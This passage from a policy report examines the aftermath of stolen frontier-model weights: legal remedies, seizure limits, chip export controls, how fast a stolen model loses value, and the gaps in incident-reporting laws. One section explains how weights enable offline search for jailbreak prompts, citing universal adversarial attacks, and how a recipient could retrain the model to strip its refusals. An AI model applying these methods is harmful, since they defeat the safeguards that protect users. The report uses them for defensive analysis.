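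Historians also have to decide what to credit to spies. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project that described the main ways of making bomb material. Soviet engineers could have learned from the report without spies, though it left out the details that Fuchs and Hall supplied.

In September 1951, in its second test, the Soviet Union exploded a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. The timing fits Holloway's estimate, but the designers had already built the first bomb, so they might have taken longer without the stolen design. Two years is a reasonable middle estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a year in either direction.

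### Court orders and damages

A developer in the United States would probably rely on trade secret law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can order someone to stop using a secret and to pay the owner for its losses and for what the thief gained. If the theft was wilful, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

The law gives the owner three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Taking a long time to detect the theft therefore doesn't automatically rule out a lawsuit, but a developer that kept logs and never read them might have to explain why it didn't find the theft sooner.

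American courts have some power over foreign companies that do business in the United States. In 2008 the Chinese radio maker Hytera hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who took thousands of confidential documents with them. Motorola sued in 2017, and a jury awarded it $765 million in 2020, although judges later reduced the sum. In April 2024 a judge in Chicago temporarily barred Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world because it had pursued a competing case in China against her orders. Within days, Hytera moved to withdraw the Chinese case.

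This worked because Hytera had American sales to lose. A company with no business or property in the United States could ignore such an order, and foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits over espionage. Courts can reach the insider more easily, but the insider can't pay for the damage. Linwei Ding's restitution of nearly $190,000 would cover a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

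If the thief put the weights online, the developer could lose trade secret protection, because information that becomes generally known stops being a trade secret. The developer could still sue the thief but would struggle to stop strangers from using the weights. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown requests to websites, but people were already passing copies through a file-sharing network.

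### Why a copy abroad can't be recalled

In extraordinary cases, the 2016 law lets a US court order the seizure of stolen material without warning the person who has it. Seizure could solve the problem if investigators reach the thief before the weights leave the country. Google discovered Ding's uploads just early enough for the FBI to search before his flight.

But seizing a drive does not show that it holds the only copy of the weights. Someone can make another copy in hours and hide it, and even an honest recipient would find it hard to prove that none remained. If the weights are in another country, investigators would also need help from the local police, whose government may be the recipient.

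The developer can't disable the copy remotely either, because stolen weights run without any connection to its servers. However, a thief who took an encrypted file without the key couldn't run the model.

### Sanctions, export controls and sabotage

Sanctions can make a stolen model less profitable, but they don't stop anyone from running it.

Export controls on AI chips restrict how widely the recipient can use the stolen model. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 chips can hold the two-terabyte model from the earlier example, and two ordinary servers contain 16. (Running the model takes some extra memory, but compressing the weights can free up more than enough.) Export controls are unlikely to keep a determined government from getting two servers, but they are more likely to prevent it from serving millions of users or running thousands of copies for research.

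In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Such a rule could add to the charges against an insider, but a thief would ignore the licence requirement. An executive order of June 2026 aims to protect American intellectual property from adversaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). American law enforcement would still have little power over a file in another country.

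A government could attack the computers that hold the copies. (US law prohibits American companies from breaking into someone else's system, even to recover stolen data.) If an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy, the chance of destroying all *n* copies is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five copies and 35 per cent for ten. A single copy on a disconnected drive would probably survive, so the government would risk retaliation and might interrupt use of the model only briefly.

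### What the developer can still do

Discovery is most useful for protecting what the thief has not yet taken. The developer can cancel the suspect's access, save its logs before they expire, find out how the thief got the copy out and close that route. It can also check whether the same person took training code or the next model, and that check could matter more than anything it does about the stolen copy.

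The developer can also warn its government. Intelligence agencies can then look for signs of who received the weights, and officials can revise their forecasts of what a rival state can do. Other developers could check whether someone has stolen from them in the same way.

The developer also needs to prepare for attacks on the model it still offers to customers. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the chance of a forbidden answer. They can test millions of prompts without leaving a record in the developer's logs, then use the successful ones on the public service.

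*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, showed that this danger is realistic. The researchers used the weights of openly available models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen, although they seldom worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. A thief with the exact weights of the public model could develop attacks on it directly, without relying on attacks that carry over from a different model.

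A developer that knows about the theft can search for these weaknesses itself, add separate filters that check questions and answers, and replace the model sooner than planned. The filters help only if the thief did not steal them too. Replacement works best if the new model is substantially different, because a lightly retrained version may share many of the old one's weaknesses.

None of this limits what the recipient does with its own copy. The recipient can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and filters on the developer's servers will not affect the copy.

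### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model loses value as developers release better ones. If its usefulness halves every *h* months, the share of its total value that the recipient has already used after *t* months is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The table applies this to three detection lags, which are close to those in the xAI, Google and Fuchs cases. It assumes that the recipient starts using the model immediately.

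| Theft discovered after | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 6 months | Half-life of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 19 months | 99% | 89% | 67% |
| 8 years | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.6% |

The six-month half-life is an assumption, but it seems plausible given OpenAI's recent releases. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. US agencies list GPT-5.5 among the models that Chinese companies were distilling by mid-2026, and OpenAI had released Astra by early September, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI therefore replaced GPT-5 at least twice in about 13 months. However, a model doesn't necessarily lose half its usefulness when it is replaced, and a recipient could keep a stolen model competitive for longer by training it further.

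How quickly stolen information loses its value also depends on how it is used. A company that sells access to a stolen model loses customers when a better one appears, but a criminal who wants help with a weapon may find the old model just as useful years later. Fuchs's information also lost value slowly, since a plutonium bomb built to a 1945 design would still be devastating today.

If the theft is discovered after three weeks, a remedy could save at most the remaining 92 per cent of the value. Discovery alone does not save it, because the recipient can go on using the model. If chip controls and sanctions reduced the recipient's use by 30 per cent from the day of discovery, they would deny it about 28 per cent of the total value when discovery took three weeks, but only about 3 per cent when it took 19 months.

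### When others learn of the theft

Governments, customers and other developers can respond to a theft only after they hear about it, which may be long after the company does. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how its technology worked. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach about 15 months later, from *The New York Times*.

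OpenAI also did not tell federal law enforcement. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they kept the breach private because no customer or partner information had been taken. They may have been right about the hacker, but no agency able to investigate foreign intelligence services had a chance to check. Fortune (2024) reported that the breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, to send the board a memo about security.

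If someone had stolen weights whose value halves every six months, and the public had learned of the theft after the same 15 months, the recipient would already have used about 82 per cent of that value. One might expect three newer sets of rules and commitments to shorten such a delay.

| | Covers theft of weights? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
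| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that follow the code | 5 days from becoming aware | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| US accord of September 2026 | No specific duty | None | The company's own board committee |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. But *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) makes the theft of weights a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An employee could hand a leading model to a foreign government, and the developer would not have to report it under the law unless someone was hurt. By then, the developer might not know that its model was involved.

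The law also has no systematic check on whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This can work slowly, as the press did make OpenAI's breach public.

The EU code is much stronger on this point. Its text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. It defines exfiltration to include access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor", which should cover an employee who is allowed to read the weights but not to take them away, although the code does not say so explicitly. A company must report what it knows within five days, update the report at least every four weeks and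 submit a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

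On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee that receives their reports, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). An auditor might help by discovering that a company's monitoring would miss a large copy, but the accord sets no deadline for telling anyone outside the company about a theft. OpenAI's board knew about the 2023 breach, so reports to a board committee would not have informed the government or the public any sooner.

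The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Axios reported that a separate White House AI framework had no process for public incident reporting, and that Congress had passed no law on the subject as of early September.

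New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline than California's when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or learn enough to reasonably believe, that a reportable one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours, a company will find it harder to delay its report by prolonging its investigation. The version the governor signed in December 2025 counted stolen weights as reportable if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as National Law Review explains. That is a better test for theft than California's, because a government can act on a risk before anyone is injured.

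A company may have good reasons not to announce a theft immediately, since publicity could prompt the thief to destroy evidence or leave the country, and could lead other hackers to try the same route. A confidential report would let the authorities start work without alerting the thief or other hackers. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so extending the law's reporting requirement to all thefts of weights would not force companies to publicise them.
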